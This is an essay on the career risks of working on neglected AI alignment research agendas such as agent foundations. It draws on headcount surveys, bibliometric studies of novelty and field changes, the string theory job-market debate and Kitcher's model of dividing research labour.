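# Who should carry unfashionable AI alignment agendas: tenure, independence and career risk

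## What an unfashionable alignment agenda is and who might carry one

AI alignment is research aimed at making artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. It began in the early 2000s with a few people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, who worked mostly on theory. Most alignment researchers now study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their work is called prosaic alignment, which means research, mostly experimental, on AI systems built much like today's.

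An alignment agenda is a research programme with its own framing of the alignment problem, its own methods and a sequence of planned results. It is unfashionable if it has few researchers, jobs and funders relative to the field's main work, and if nobody has yet refuted or confirmed it. A holdout is a researcher who keeps working on such an agenda after most of the field has moved to other work.

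Backing an unfashionable agenda instead of a mainstream one usually harms a researcher's career. The career risk is the income, position and reputation that the researcher can expect to lose. A student with no publications stands to lose different things from a professor with a permanent post, so a field that wants to keep an unfashionable agenda going has to think about who should do the work, as well as whether it is worth doing.

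Four agendas come up often in discussions of the problem. Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual work on what agents, goals and reasoning are, and its results are meant to apply to any advanced AI. The learning-theoretic agenda, which the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy leads, aims to develop one mathematical theory of intelligent agents that covers both humans and AIs and specifies what it means for two agents to be aligned. Natural abstractions, associated with the researcher John Wentworth, aims to explain how minds form concepts and when one mind's concepts translate into another's. Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that some researchers, mainly at the non-profit Timaeus, use to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training.

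The work can look odd to an outsider. Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) describes a working day of reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems. Altair adds that he has never yet thought he needed an experiment next.

### Neglected, refuted or merely new

An agenda may have few researchers because someone has refuted it, by showing either that a result it depends on is false or that the result does not help once obtained. There is no case for continuing to work on such an agenda.

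An agenda may also have few researchers because it is new. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a language model on one narrow antisocial task can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a series of annual surveys of the field, describes it as a new agenda that quickly led to a stream of exciting work. People joined as soon as they heard of it, so nobody had to keep working on it while it was unpopular.

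People have known about a neglected agenda for years and most have chosen to work on something else, but whether it works is still an open question.

The number of people working on an agenda is a poor guide to its health. Sparse coding is an attempt to separate the activity inside a language model into features that a human can interpret. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind published negative results for the agenda's main tool and made it a lower priority. Arb Research nonetheless estimated that 50 to 100 full-time researchers worked on sparse coding that year, and listed 44 pieces of work. One team's negative results do not refute an agenda, but they show that even a crowded one can have a published case against it.

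### Where the researchers and the money are

Arb Research's survey is also the most recent headcount by agenda. Its figures are in full-time equivalents, so two people working half time count as one.

| Agenda | Activity | Arb Research's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjusting a model's outputs during and after training | over 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Working out the algorithms inside a trained network | 100–200 |
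| Capability evaluations | Testing what a model can do | 100 or more |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to expose bad behaviour | 100 or more |
| Learning dynamics, including singular learning theory | Tracking how structure forms in training | 10–50 |
| Natural abstractions | Theory of concepts | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Theory of agents and their alignment | 3 |
| Agent foundations | Theory of agency, goals and reasoning | none given; eight names listed |

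These numbers are rough. The reviewers are not specialists in most of what they cover, spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They also concede that they mostly capture legible work, meaning work on which one can already write a paper. Many unfashionable agendas are not legible, in that an outsider such as a grantmaker or a hiring committee cannot easily see that the work is good. The survey therefore probably undercounts holdouts, though the undercount would have to be very large to explain a gap of fifty to one.

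The figure at the top of the table is also open to doubt, because over 500 people work on iterative alignment only if engineers who tune commercial chatbots to follow instructions count as alignment researchers. Counts limited to dedicated safety organisations and teams put the whole technical field at about 600 people in 2025. The learning-theoretic agenda is tiny by either count.

However, an agenda can have few researchers without being unfashionable. Arb Research estimates that Scientist AI, a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to build AI systems that model the world without pursuing goals in it, also has between one and ten researchers. Its listed funders include the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British government research agency. A young researcher who joins Bengio risks the research failing, but takes little social risk.

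Most of the AI industry funds iterative alignment. Outside the companies, the most prominent funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to advanced AI, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving. The article argues that funders and researchers live and work so close together that a few ideas come to dominate, and research concentrates in a few small clusters instead of spreading across more approaches.

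Unfashionable agendas do get grants. Coefficient Giving and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, are among the listed funders of the learning-theoretic agenda. AISI's *Learning Theory* sets out an area of research on how training shapes the way a model generalises. Their main shortage is of research posts, and competition for posts is not easing. By one estimate, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026.

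### The argument for holdouts

Why should anyone want holdouts? The usual argument has three premises:

1. The field may be wrong about its main approach.
2. An agenda that everyone has dropped is slow to restart.
3. A few researchers can keep an agenda alive cheaply.

If all three hold, a field gains very little by letting its unfashionable agendas lapse, and it may lose years when delay would do the most harm.

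Holding out on a neglected agenda is worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *V* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that the main approach fails, *q* is the probability that the neglected agenda supplies what is missing, given that failure, *V* is the value of having the agenda ready at that point instead of having to start it again, and *c* is the cost of keeping it going until then. If *p* is 30 per cent and *q* is 2 per cent, *V* has to be at least about 170 times *c*. People who think that failed alignment would be a catastrophe will find this condition easy to meet, but that should make them suspicious, since almost any agenda meets it if the stakes are high enough and *q* is above zero. The inequality shows what one has to estimate, but not whether a particular agenda deserves a holdout or how many researchers it should have, the latter being a matter for models of the division of research labour.

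The first premise has the most support. Alignment researchers surveyed for *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) did not think that the field was on track to solve alignment, or that current agendas covered the space of plausible approaches well. They also knew the field's opinions fairly well, since they were good at predicting what their colleagues thought of each research direction. This is evidence of doubt among the people best placed to judge, but it is two years old and does not show which missing approach would have helped.

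The evidence for the second premise is thinner, and the premise is much stronger for mathematical agendas than for experimental ones. Newcomers can read the papers that departed researchers leave behind, but this is slow when an agenda has its own mathematics. The learning-theoretic agenda relies on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of belief and decision under uncertainty that its own researchers developed and that few people encounter in graduate school. *My research agenda in agent foundations*, by an independent researcher who took up the subject at the beginning of 2022, compares the stage and scope of the work to starting a PhD. If that is the typical point of entry, a field that dropped agent foundations and later tried to revive it would wait years for its first competent recruits. Research on emergent misalignment, by contrast, grew quickly because anyone who could already fine-tune a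 language model could join in.

The third premise rests on arithmetic. By Arb Research's figures, at most 13 people work on the learning-theoretic agenda and natural abstractions combined. If each costs an illustrative $200,000 a year with overheads, the total is $2.6 million a year. That is cheap for a large funder such as Coefficient Giving, which has been spending roughly $100 million a year on advanced AI as a whole. The premise does not account for what may be a large sacrifice by the 13 people, who give up other work and other careers.

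### Is the neglect deserved?

One objection is that some agendas have few researchers because competent people have noticed that they do not work. For those agendas, *q* in the inequality would be close to zero.

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who soon afterwards worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued that almost all progress in deep learning had come from experiment, often from crude tricks and intuition, rather than from sophisticated theory. He expected progress in alignment to come the same way, so he was deeply sceptical that abstract work on decision theory and similar topics would succeed without contact with actual machine learning systems.

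Altair's account of his working day makes the objection harder to answer. An agenda that runs no experiments cannot have an experiment go against it. The lack of a refutation is then only weak evidence in its favor, because refuting it may not be possible.

An agenda can be neglected for many reasons besides failure. Companies pay for work that improves their products, hiring committees prefer work they can judge, and students go where there are supervisors. MIRI, the main home of agent foundations for two decades, wound down its technical research in 2024, and researchers in the area complain that many people took one institute's despair as a verdict on every similar approach. A low headcount is therefore weak evidence that *q* is low, though none of this raises *q*.

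Researchers also didn't choose agendas according to Aschenbrenner's arguments. He was just as doubtful that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, would succeed in time, yet it became one of the largest agendas in the table. It is still unclear whether he was wrong, since Google DeepMind has recently pulled back from some of that work. Either way, something other than his scepticism must explain why only the other agenda ended up short of researchers.

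Aschenbrenner also accepted the first premise. He thought that the AI companies' plan, to improve current techniques step by step and then use AI to help with the rest, might well fail and should not be the only plan. But he disputed whether abstract theory belonged among the alternatives. This is the main disagreement, and the state of the job market cannot settle it.

Like experiments, theoretical work can fail. The planned theorem may turn out to be false, or true only under assumptions that no real system meets. Critics look for such failures, and Arb Research lists published critiques of the learning-theoretic agenda, natural abstractions and singular learning theory. If an agenda's researchers can name the result that would make them give up, they can reasonably claim that it is neglected rather than refuted. If they can't, the objection stands, and a funder can't tell whether they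 are being patient or stubborn.

### Who might carry an agenda

If at least one agenda passes this test, someone has to work on it. A carrier is the kind of person or organisation that does this work, and there are five main candidates.

Junior researchers are students and people in their first few research jobs. Senior researchers have a publication record and a reputation, but not necessarily a secure post. Tenured academics have all three. A university cannot end a tenured academic's post because of the direction of their research. Academics earn tenure after a fixed trial period, commonly five to seven years. Tenure protects their salary but does not guarantee grants, students or the respect of colleagues.

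Independent researchers live on grants, savings or paid work on the side, and often publish on forums such as LessWrong, where much of the alignment field discusses its work. Because they have no employer, nobody can order them to change topic, but they also have no guaranteed salary for the next year.

The last candidate is an institute founded to pursue a particular agenda. Its ability to keep doing so depends heavily on whether it has core funding, which is money given to an organisation or a person for general use over several years. A project grant pays for only one piece of work, so an institute that relies on project grants has to keep persuading outsiders to fund the next one. This is hard when outsiders already doubt the agenda.

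AI companies are missing from this list, although they employ many of the field's researchers. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a theory-focused non-profit, told Transformer that he had been relatively well insulated from commercial pressure at OpenAI. He suspected that this would be different now. A company may support a researcher with an unfashionable agenda for a while, but it has little reason to promise that support for a decade.

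People who might carry an unfashionable agenda differ in three ways. The first is how well they can do the work, which depends on whether they have the mathematics, the time and the colleagues to make progress. The second is their opportunity cost, the value of the best other work they could have done. Someone with a lower opportunity cost for a task has a comparative advantage in it, even if another person would do it better. The third is career risk, the chance that years on a neglected agenda leave them with no publications that count, no post and no easy way back.

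These considerations can favor different people. A brilliant young mathematician might do the work best and also have the most to lose by doing it. The loss could be financial as well as reputational, since the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

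## How backing a neglected agenda costs a career

Suppose a student with a good mathematics degree decides to work on agent foundations. She first needs a mentor, but Arb Research could list only eight people for the whole agenda. A student of language models can find a supervisor in most large computer science departments. Supervisors steer students away from problems that others have already failed to solve, introduce them to collaborators and write the recommendation letters that get them their next post. Without a supervisor, she will probably start slowly and repeat other people's mistakes.

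If she gets a result anyway, someone has to judge it. A pure mathematician can check a proof in infra-Bayesianism but may not know whether the theorem matters for alignment, while an alignment researcher who works on language models may have views on that but can't check the proof. Funding panels have the same difficulty. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) cites studies in which grant panels marked down novel proposals. It attributes this less to biased reviewers than to the difficulty of evaluating work that has no established community of qualified reviewers. It also cites evidence that journal referees and editors favor novel manuscripts, so she may find it easier to publish an unusual paper than to get funding for her next unusual project.

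A neglected community can try to solve this problem by founding its own venue. Until 2012, most machine learning researchers thought deep neural networks were impractical and inelegant. In 2013, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a deep learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, and within a few years it was one of the three most influential in machine learning. But deep learning had already had its breakthrough before the conference was founded, when a network called AlexNet did far better than its rivals at recognising images. If eight researchers founded a venue without a breakthrough, they would mostly be reviewing each other's papers.

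Results also come slowly, and some never become papers. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent about a decade working on the alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), written as tsvibt, he tells newcomers to work out why five proposals for safe AGI fail, then invent one or two of their own and work out why those fail too. If this is the right way to learn, a diligent newcomer could learn a great deal in a year and still have nothing to put on a CV.

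*Risky Business* (Musser, 2026) describes work by the biologist Carl Bergstrom and the statistician Kevin Gross on how researchers discourage each other from taking risks. Scientists judge one another by output, so they will hold a failed project against the researcher who took the risk. Even forgiving colleagues prefer a finished paper to an account of why there isn't one.

Good results may not lead to a job either. AI companies and the larger safety organisations mostly want people who can train models, run experiments and write software, but our student has spent three years proving theorems about idealised agents. When her money runs out, she has to explain those years to a mainstream employer, who can't easily tell whether she made a serious attempt at a very hard problem and failed, or did very little.

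### Why the hardest problems are illegible

Benson-Tilsen thinks these troubles fall most heavily on people who work on the most important problems. In his view, aligning an AGI requires understanding minds, which are large, complicated and unlike anything researchers already know how to think about. Researchers have to ask what values and concepts are without a settled method for answering. He thinks those who keep to tidy empirical or mathematical questions are choosing what is easier to study over what matters most. The important problems therefore tend to be illegible, and people who choose them can expect less funding, fewer research positions, less mentorship and fewer collaborators.

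Benson-Tilsen's view is harsher than a general defence of theory. In the comments under his post, he compares alignment to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece, and most agent foundations work to mathematicians amusing themselves. Such work is healthy to have around and eventually leads to calculus, which a moon flight needs, but it takes a very long time. A researcher could therefore give up a good deal to work on agent foundations and still, in Benson-Tilsen's view, not be working on the hardest part.

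He claims that important problems are usually illegible, but he offers the post as quick advice, explicitly without evidence or justification, so the claim needs support from elsewhere. One reason to believe a weaker version is that researchers crowd into any problem that is both important and easy to judge, so the important problems that remain neglected are disproportionately hard to judge. However, a great deal of bad research is hard to judge too. Illegibility can explain why good work goes unfunded, but it gives a funder no reason to think that a particular unfunded project is good.

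Benson-Tilsen warns that people often make sacrifices they could have avoided, and he advises researchers to do some legible work on the side and keep a way out wherever they can. He would also rather people admit they are unwilling to make sacrifices than take a job near the problem and persuade themselves that they are working on it. This advice is sensible, but legible work takes time away from the agenda, and he accepts that anyone who really wants to help will probably have to give something up.

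### A formula for the career cost

One can turn the career risk into a single figure, the career cost:

career cost = (1 − *q*) × *D*

Here *q* is the chance that the researcher gets recognised results before the funding ends, and *D* is what the researcher loses on returning to mainstream work without them. This *q* differs from the one in the earlier inequality, which was the chance that the agenda supplies what the field is missing. An agenda can supply what the field is missing and still produce no recognised results within a three-year grant.

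Some invented figures illustrate the formula. Suppose a postdoc and a tenured professor take up the same agenda, and each has a 10 per cent chance of recognised results in time. Without such results, the postdoc would lose $200,000 in earnings and delayed promotion, while the professor, whose salary continues, would lose $20,000.

| | *q* | *D* | Career cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | 0.1 | $200,000 | $180,000 |
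| Tenured professor | 0.1 | $20,000 | $18,000 |

The postdoc's cost is ten times the professor's, although they do the same work with the same chance of success. When *q* is this low, changes in *D* affect the cost much more than changes in *q*. Doubling the postdoc's chance of success to 20 per cent would save $20,000, whereas halving the loss on return would save $90,000. An exit grant, money promised in advance to support a return to other work, would reduce *D*.

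In practice, *q* and *D* are connected. A longer grant raises *q* by giving a researcher more time to get results, but it also raises *D* by leaving a longer gap to explain if none arrive. This tradeoff is a particular problem for theoretical agendas, since a short grant may be too short to produce any result.

The formula treats a 90 per cent chance of losing $200,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $180,000, but someone with debts or children may reasonably fear the gamble more. It also leaves out isolation, which can be severe if only two other people in the world understand one's work, and any benefit of success beyond avoiding the loss. *D* will be smaller for a theorist who has kept up with programming and statistics, because those skills transfer.

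*D* also depends on what the researcher would otherwise have had. Bergstrom told Musser that he used to advise graduate students to play it safe, until one replied that the academic job market was so close to hopeless that an aggressive gamble made sense. The student had a point, because someone with a 5 per cent chance of a mainstream post gives up much less by leaving than someone with a 50 per cent chance. So many people now finish AI safety fellowships that many newcomers to alignment may be closer to 5 per cent. Even for them *D* is above zero, because they could have taken well-paid work in industry instead.

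### Whether novel papers repay the risk

No one has measured *q* or *D* for alignment researchers. The nearest evidence comes from large studies of publications in other sciences. The first question is whether risky research in those sciences earns enough recognition to make up for its failures.

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, compared citations to conventional and novel research in biomedical chemistry. They built a network of chemicals from about 6.5 million abstracts, linking two chemicals if they appeared in the same article. They then sorted articles by what each added to the network. Repeat articles, which studied only known links, averaged 8.38 citations. New articles, which added at least one link between known chemicals, averaged 11.00. Jump articles, which introduced a chemical that nobody had studied before,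 averaged 12.90.

These averages favour people who take risks, but they cover only projects that produced a publication. A scientist who wants as many citations as possible has to multiply each average by the chance of publishing. Since jump projects average 12.90 citations and repeat projects 8.38, jump projects match repeat projects only if they lead to a paper at least 65 per cent as often. If nine in ten repeat projects led to a paper, almost six in ten jump projects would have to do so. Foster and colleagues thought this unlikely and concluded that the extra citations do not compensate for the extra risk. When the study came out in a journal in 2015, Foster called innovative research a gamble whose average reward does not justify the risk. His remark appeared in an article by his university, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which PsyPost republished as *Pressure to ‘publish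 or perish’ may discourage innovative research, UCLA study suggests*.

The weak point is that failed projects don't appear in the data, so Foster and colleagues could calculate the success rate a risky project needs but had to guess the rate it has. Their guess is reasonable, and probably more so for alignment. The alignment equivalent of a repeat project might be running a standard evaluation on a newly released model, which nearly always gives the researcher something to write up, whereas trying to prove a theorem about idealised agents may not.

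Some scientists take risks in their research even if citations don't make up for them. Foster and colleagues found that winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had made more of the rare, risky moves than typical scientists had, and they suggest that some people gamble for a place in history. That may also be true of some researchers who stay with neglected alignment agendas, although many would name the danger from AI as their reason. Whatever their motive, they still need an income if the gamble fails.

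Recognition can also come too late to help a career. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) followed 661,643 research articles published in 2001, across all disciplines, for 15 years. They counted an article as novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier article had cited together, and scored it higher the less those journals had in common. They classed the top 1 per cent of articles in each field as highly novel.

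Compared with articles that made no new pairings, highly novel articles had 57 per cent higher odds of being among the 1 per cent most cited in their field and year. They also had 15 per cent higher odds of being in the bottom tenth rather than the middle. A highly novel article still almost certainly won't reach the top 1 per cent, because so few articles do.

The delay matters more for careers. In the first couple of years after publication, highly novel articles were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited. Within their own field the disadvantage lasted seven years, and their eventual success came from readers in other fields. They also appeared in less prestigious journals, whose impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles) was 17 per cent lower than for comparable work. Wang and colleagues give the example of a 2004 paper on imaging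 brain tissue, which entered the top 1 per cent in biology only in 2012. Universities usually decide on tenure sooner than that, relying on the opinion of people in the candidate's own field, so a scientist could lose a post for work that is widely admired a few years later.

The finding applies only partly to alignment. Wang and colleagues measured novelty, which is different from neglect. Agent foundations is two decades old, and a new paper on it may cite the same decision theory and logic as earlier papers and so not count as novel. Citations also matter less in a small field where grantmakers often know the applicants and much of the work appears on forums. But alignment researchers are probably also slow to credit unfashionable work in their own field. Those who stay with a neglected agenda have little reason to expect otherwise, because most of their colleagues have already decided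 to work on something else.

### The price of changing field

Researchers who give up a neglected agenda have to move to another area, where their papers tend to be cited less. In *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025), Hill and colleagues examined 26 million papers and 1.7 million US patents to see what happens when researchers leave their usual areas. Musser reports that just over 7 per cent of papers by veterans of a discipline were among the most-cited 5 per cent, compared with 2 per cent of papers by newcomers. The further researchers moved, the worse their papers did, and the penalty has grown over the decades. The penalty also affected scientists who switched to COVID-19 research, despite the obvious demand for their work.

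Hill and colleagues attribute most of this to the difficulty of learning a new subject. Younger and older scientists were affected alike, which would be odd if the only cause were the loss of an established reputation. If Hill and colleagues are right, a returning holdout's main problem would be out-of-date knowledge, which training can fix, rather than employers' prejudice, which would be harder to deal with.

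These figures probably overstate *D* for alignment. A move from agent foundations to experiments on language models is shorter than many moves in the data, and some theorists already know a fair amount of machine learning. Researchers who change field may also differ from those who stay. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) found in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* that people applying to change field at the start of a PhD had somewhat lower undergraduate grades than other applicants.

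Xiang and colleagues studied all 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one large American public university between 2013 and 2023. After controlling for grades, test scores and other characteristics, they found that an average-sized change of field was associated with a 5.3 per cent lower chance of admission, or 0.8 percentage points on a base of 15 per cent. A grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale was associated with a similar reduction. Among those who enrolled, an average-sized change was associated with a 10.7 per cent lower rate of graduating at any given time. Students who changed field had about as many publications and citations as the others.

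For someone who leaves an unfashionable agenda early enough to begin a PhD in machine learning, this is fairly reassuring. The penalty at admission is small, and applicants with a referee who had published in the new field appeared to avoid about three quarters of it, though the result was statistically significant on only two of the three measures of distance between fields. Someone who stays with the agenda but writes an occasional paper with a mainstream collaborator may gain such a referee, which is one practical form of the line of retreat that Benson-Tilsen recommends.

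Sticking with earlier work also has a downside, even for researchers who keep publishing. Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 people who had published at one of the two leading machine learning conferences in the decade before deep learning took over. They scored each person's new papers from 0 to 100 for similarity to that person's earlier ones. From 2013 on, ten extra points of similarity were associated with about 0.3 more papers a year at those conferences, but also with a citation ranking nearly two percentile points lower for the papers.

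This is the closest of these studies to AI, and the effect is modest. Most of the researchers were well established, with more than a decade of work behind them on average, and were still publishing in the best venues. A student in agent foundations may never reach that position. Many of the researchers were also persisting with methods that deep learning had overtaken, whereas nobody has yet shown that the neglected alignment agendas are worse than their rivals. The study is therefore better evidence of how a field treats people who don't follow its direction than of whether they should have followed it.

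### String theory and the job market in physics

Physicists argued publicly about these career risks twenty years ago, when string theory, which treats particles as vibrations of tiny strings, was the leading attempt to unify the forces of nature. In *Why No New Einstein*, a 2005 essay in Physics Today, the theoretical physicist Lee Smolin complained that young theorists working on alternatives to string theory had great difficulty finding any academic position in the United States. Several young string theorists told him that they had no time for their own questions because they had to follow each year's trend to get recommendations from senior people.

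Smolin had been through something similar. In *The Trouble With Physics*, published the following year, he recalled training as a particle physicist to look conventional, then applying what he learned to quantum gravity. While he was waiting to hear about jobs, a friend told him that he was unlikely to get any, because committees could not rank him against other candidates. If he wanted a career, the friend said, he should work on what everyone else was working on. He did get a postdoctoral post, at an institute that happened to be running a programme on quantum gravity that year.

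The friend was describing illegibility. On this account, a committee can reject a candidate simply because it has many applications from people whose work it can compare more easily, even if it doesn't think the candidate's agenda is wrong.

Smolin wanted special support for ambitious young theorists who pursued their own programmes. *Why no new Einstein II* (2005), a blog post, objected that the free market of ideas already strikes a very good balance between originality and reliability, so any deliberate bias would do harm. It argued that if no young theorist had persuaded others of an alternative to string theory, the most likely explanation was that no good alternative existed. Joseph Polchinski, a leading string theorist, explained in *Guest Post* (2007), an open letter to Smolin, that he had instead decided to stick to the physics when reviewing Smolin's book, since he regarded the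 physics as the ultimate goal.

Polchinski's choice makes sense, because the fairness of the job market depends partly on the physics. If string theory was by far the most promising approach, a shortage of posts for its rivals would not be unfair. Smolin's testimony fits that explanation as well as his own. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing equally able candidates inside and outside string theory, and anecdotes about friends don't provide that comparison.

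The market argument works only if the people who hire can recognise promise in unfamiliar work, which Smolin's friend doubted. Even if every physics department made a sensible choice in hiring a string theorist, the discipline could still end up with almost nobody working on anything else. The same could happen in alignment, where the risk is greater because many posts are in companies that also need the work to be useful for their products.

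### Incentives in research on existential risk

The philosopher Adrian Currie makes a more general version of the complaint in *Existential risk, creativity & well-adapted science* (2019). He argues that existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term prospects, are unusually hard to study, and that a science able to deal with them would have to be creative. He defines this creativity for whole communities as well as individuals, and contemporary science does not reward it. He calls a science well adapted if its incentives suit its epistemic situation, and he concludes that people who want progress on existential risk should consider changing the incentives.

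This describes alignment fairly well. Chemists can reward finished results because other laboratories can check whether a chemical has the reported effect. Nobody can test alignment theories by letting a superhuman AI escape control and seeing which theories predicted it. If a field with so little feedback rewards only finished results, it will favor questions that researchers can finish, whether or not those are the ones that matter.

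The lack of feedback is also the best objection to relaxing the incentives. Pressure to publish is a crude way to find out whether someone is making progress, but a field that removes it needs another way, or it will protect confused researchers along with creative ones. Currie's argument is a good reason to stop treating a thin publication record as proof of failure. But a funder who accepts it still has to find people competent to judge the unpublished work, and for the smallest agendas those people are mostly the applicants themselves.

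## Comparative advantage and the division of research labour

A funder who could judge every applicant's unpublished work would still have to decide how many people should work on each agenda, and who they should be. A funder who cares about the field's total progress may want a different allocation from the one that results when researchers each choose for themselves.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrated this with a story about chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so each chemist sensibly chooses X-rays and nobody builds models. In the story only model-building could have worked, so the chemists never find the structure.

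### When a second agenda deserves its first researcher

Kitcher supposed that a method's chance of success rises with the number of people working on it. In his simplest version, each new person adds less than the one before:

chance of success = *a* × (1 − e^(−*kn*))

Here *n* is the number of researchers, *a* is the agenda's promise (its chance of success with unlimited staff) and *k* measures how quickly adding researchers raises the chance of success. To simplify the algebra, Kitcher assumed that the two methods can't both succeed, so the field's chance of success is the sum of their individual chances.

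Suppose the mainstream agenda has a promise of 50 per cent, the neglected agenda 5 per cent, and *k* is 0.1 for both. These figures are invented. The table shows how many percentage points one more researcher would add to the field's chance of success.

| Researchers already on the mainstream agenda | Gain from one more there | Gain from the first on the neglected agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.76 | 0.48 |
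| 10 | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 24 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

The first 24 researchers should join the mainstream agenda, but the 25th does more good by starting the neglected one, even though it is only a tenth as promising.

Kitcher's formula implies that a neglected agenda with promise *b* should get its first researcher once *n* exceeds ln(*a*/*b*)/*k*. Because of the logarithm, this threshold rises slowly as the neglected agenda gets less promising. If its promise were 0.5 per cent instead of 5, the mainstream agenda would need 47 researchers first instead of 24. The threshold is much more sensitive to *k*, which nobody has measured for any alignment agenda. With promise at 5 per cent and *k* at 0.01, the threshold would be 231 researchers.

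If the field has 100 researchers and *k* is 0.1, the best split is 62 on the mainstream agenda and 38 on the neglected one. The neglected agenda is a long shot, but it gets this many people because, beyond 62, more researchers would add little to the mainstream agenda. The split raises the field's chance of success from 50 to about 55 per cent. Putting only five people on the neglected agenda would raise it to 52 per cent.

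Numbers such as *a* and *b* may be meaningless. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, argue that a research programme either has sound assumptions or doesn't, so its real chance of success is one or zero. Any figure in between is an estimate by the people who assign it. This seems right, but there is still a case for dividing researchers among programmes, because a field that doesn't know which programme is sound has to act on such estimates.

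A more serious problem for holdouts is that the first researcher on an agenda may not be the most productive one. Kitcher also considered agendas that make little progress until they have a critical mass of people. If an agenda needs 20 researchers to reach its full promise, then on his second formula one researcher achieves 0.7 per cent of that promise, three achieve 6 per cent, which is more than eight times as much, and ten achieve half.

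If alignment theory works like this, a lone researcher who stays with an agenda would produce almost no results, but could still keep the knowledge alive. This would also weaken the claim that a few researchers can keep an agenda going cheaply, at least if the aim is to finish it. Whether the learning-theoretic agenda's roughly three researchers are too few depends on how output grows with the number of researchers, which nobody has measured.

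### Who should work on which agenda

Unlike Kitcher's chemists, real researchers aren't interchangeable. Suppose a field has a junior researcher and a tenured mathematician, and wants one of them on each of two agendas. It measures progress in units that are worth the same on either agenda.

| | Junior's output: mainstream / neglected | Mathematician's output: mainstream / neglected | Total if the mathematician takes the neglected agenda | Total if the junior takes it |
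|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior strong in mainstream work | 5 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Junior weak in mainstream work | 2 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 + 3 = 7 |

When the junior is strong in mainstream work, the mathematician should take the neglected agenda, even though the junior would do it better. The mathematician has the comparative advantage there, because he or she gives up 1 unit of mainstream work to produce 3, whereas the junior would give up 5 to produce 4. If a funder picked the best applicant for the neglected agenda, the junior would get it and the field would produce 3 fewer units.

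The answer changes when the junior is weak in mainstream work. The junior gives up 2 units of mainstream work to produce 4 on the neglected agenda, while the mathematician, who has perhaps learned some machine learning, would give up 3 to produce 3. The junior should therefore take the neglected agenda and the mathematician the mainstream work, for a total of 7 units instead of 5.

The table leaves out the junior's career cost. Sending the junior instead of the mathematician gains the field 2 units, so if tenure protects the mathematician from any loss, it is worth paying at most the value of 2 units to cover that cost. If a unit is worth $100,000, the limit is $200,000, slightly more than the postdoc's $180,000 career cost in the earlier example. A field that can't or won't pay should send the mathematician and accept the lower total, unless the junior is willing to bear the loss.

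Kitcher's curve suggests how a field might move from one row of the table to the other. As the mainstream agenda fills up, a junior researcher's work on it adds less to the field. With so many people now finishing AI safety fellowships, a typical graduate may add less to a popular agenda than the same graduate would have five years ago. This is an inference, and it may not hold for someone with rare engineering skills, but it suggests that funders should ask what would happen if an applicant didn't take a mainstream job. If an equally good candidate would fill it, the field loses very little.

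### Whether self-interest spreads researchers well

Researchers may spread themselves across different methods without a planner. Kitcher imagined scientists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone working on it is equally likely to win, so each person's chance is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. Crowding therefore makes a method less attractive, and some scientists switch to its rival.

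This can bring the division of labour close to the ideal. With 100 researchers, *k* at 0.1 and promises of 50 and 40 per cent, about 56 prize-seekers would choose the more promising method and 44 the other, compared with an ideal split of 51 and 49. Kitcher concluded that selfish scientists could serve their community better than scientists who all chose the method most likely to be right.

It works badly for an agenda with a small chance of success. If the promises are 50 and 5 per cent, as in the table above, each of 100 researchers on the mainstream agenda has a 0.50 per cent chance of the prize. The first to switch to the neglected agenda would have a 0.48 per cent chance, so nobody switches, although the field would do best with 38 people there. Kitcher saw that a community could get stuck like this when a method needs a critical mass, and suggested that laboratory directors might help,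 because they can move a whole group at once.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, the philosopher Michael Strevens (2003) defended the priority rule as an efficient way to spread effort across research programmes. The rule gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, even if the rule looks unfair to a scientist who comes second by a week. In Strevens's model, the priority rule draws more scientists to the most promising project than would a scheme that rewards them for what they add to their project's chance of success, and this brings the field closer to the ideal division of effort.

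He later examined how the rule might fail. *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) considers several possible causes of herding, where one programme has far more researchers than it should.

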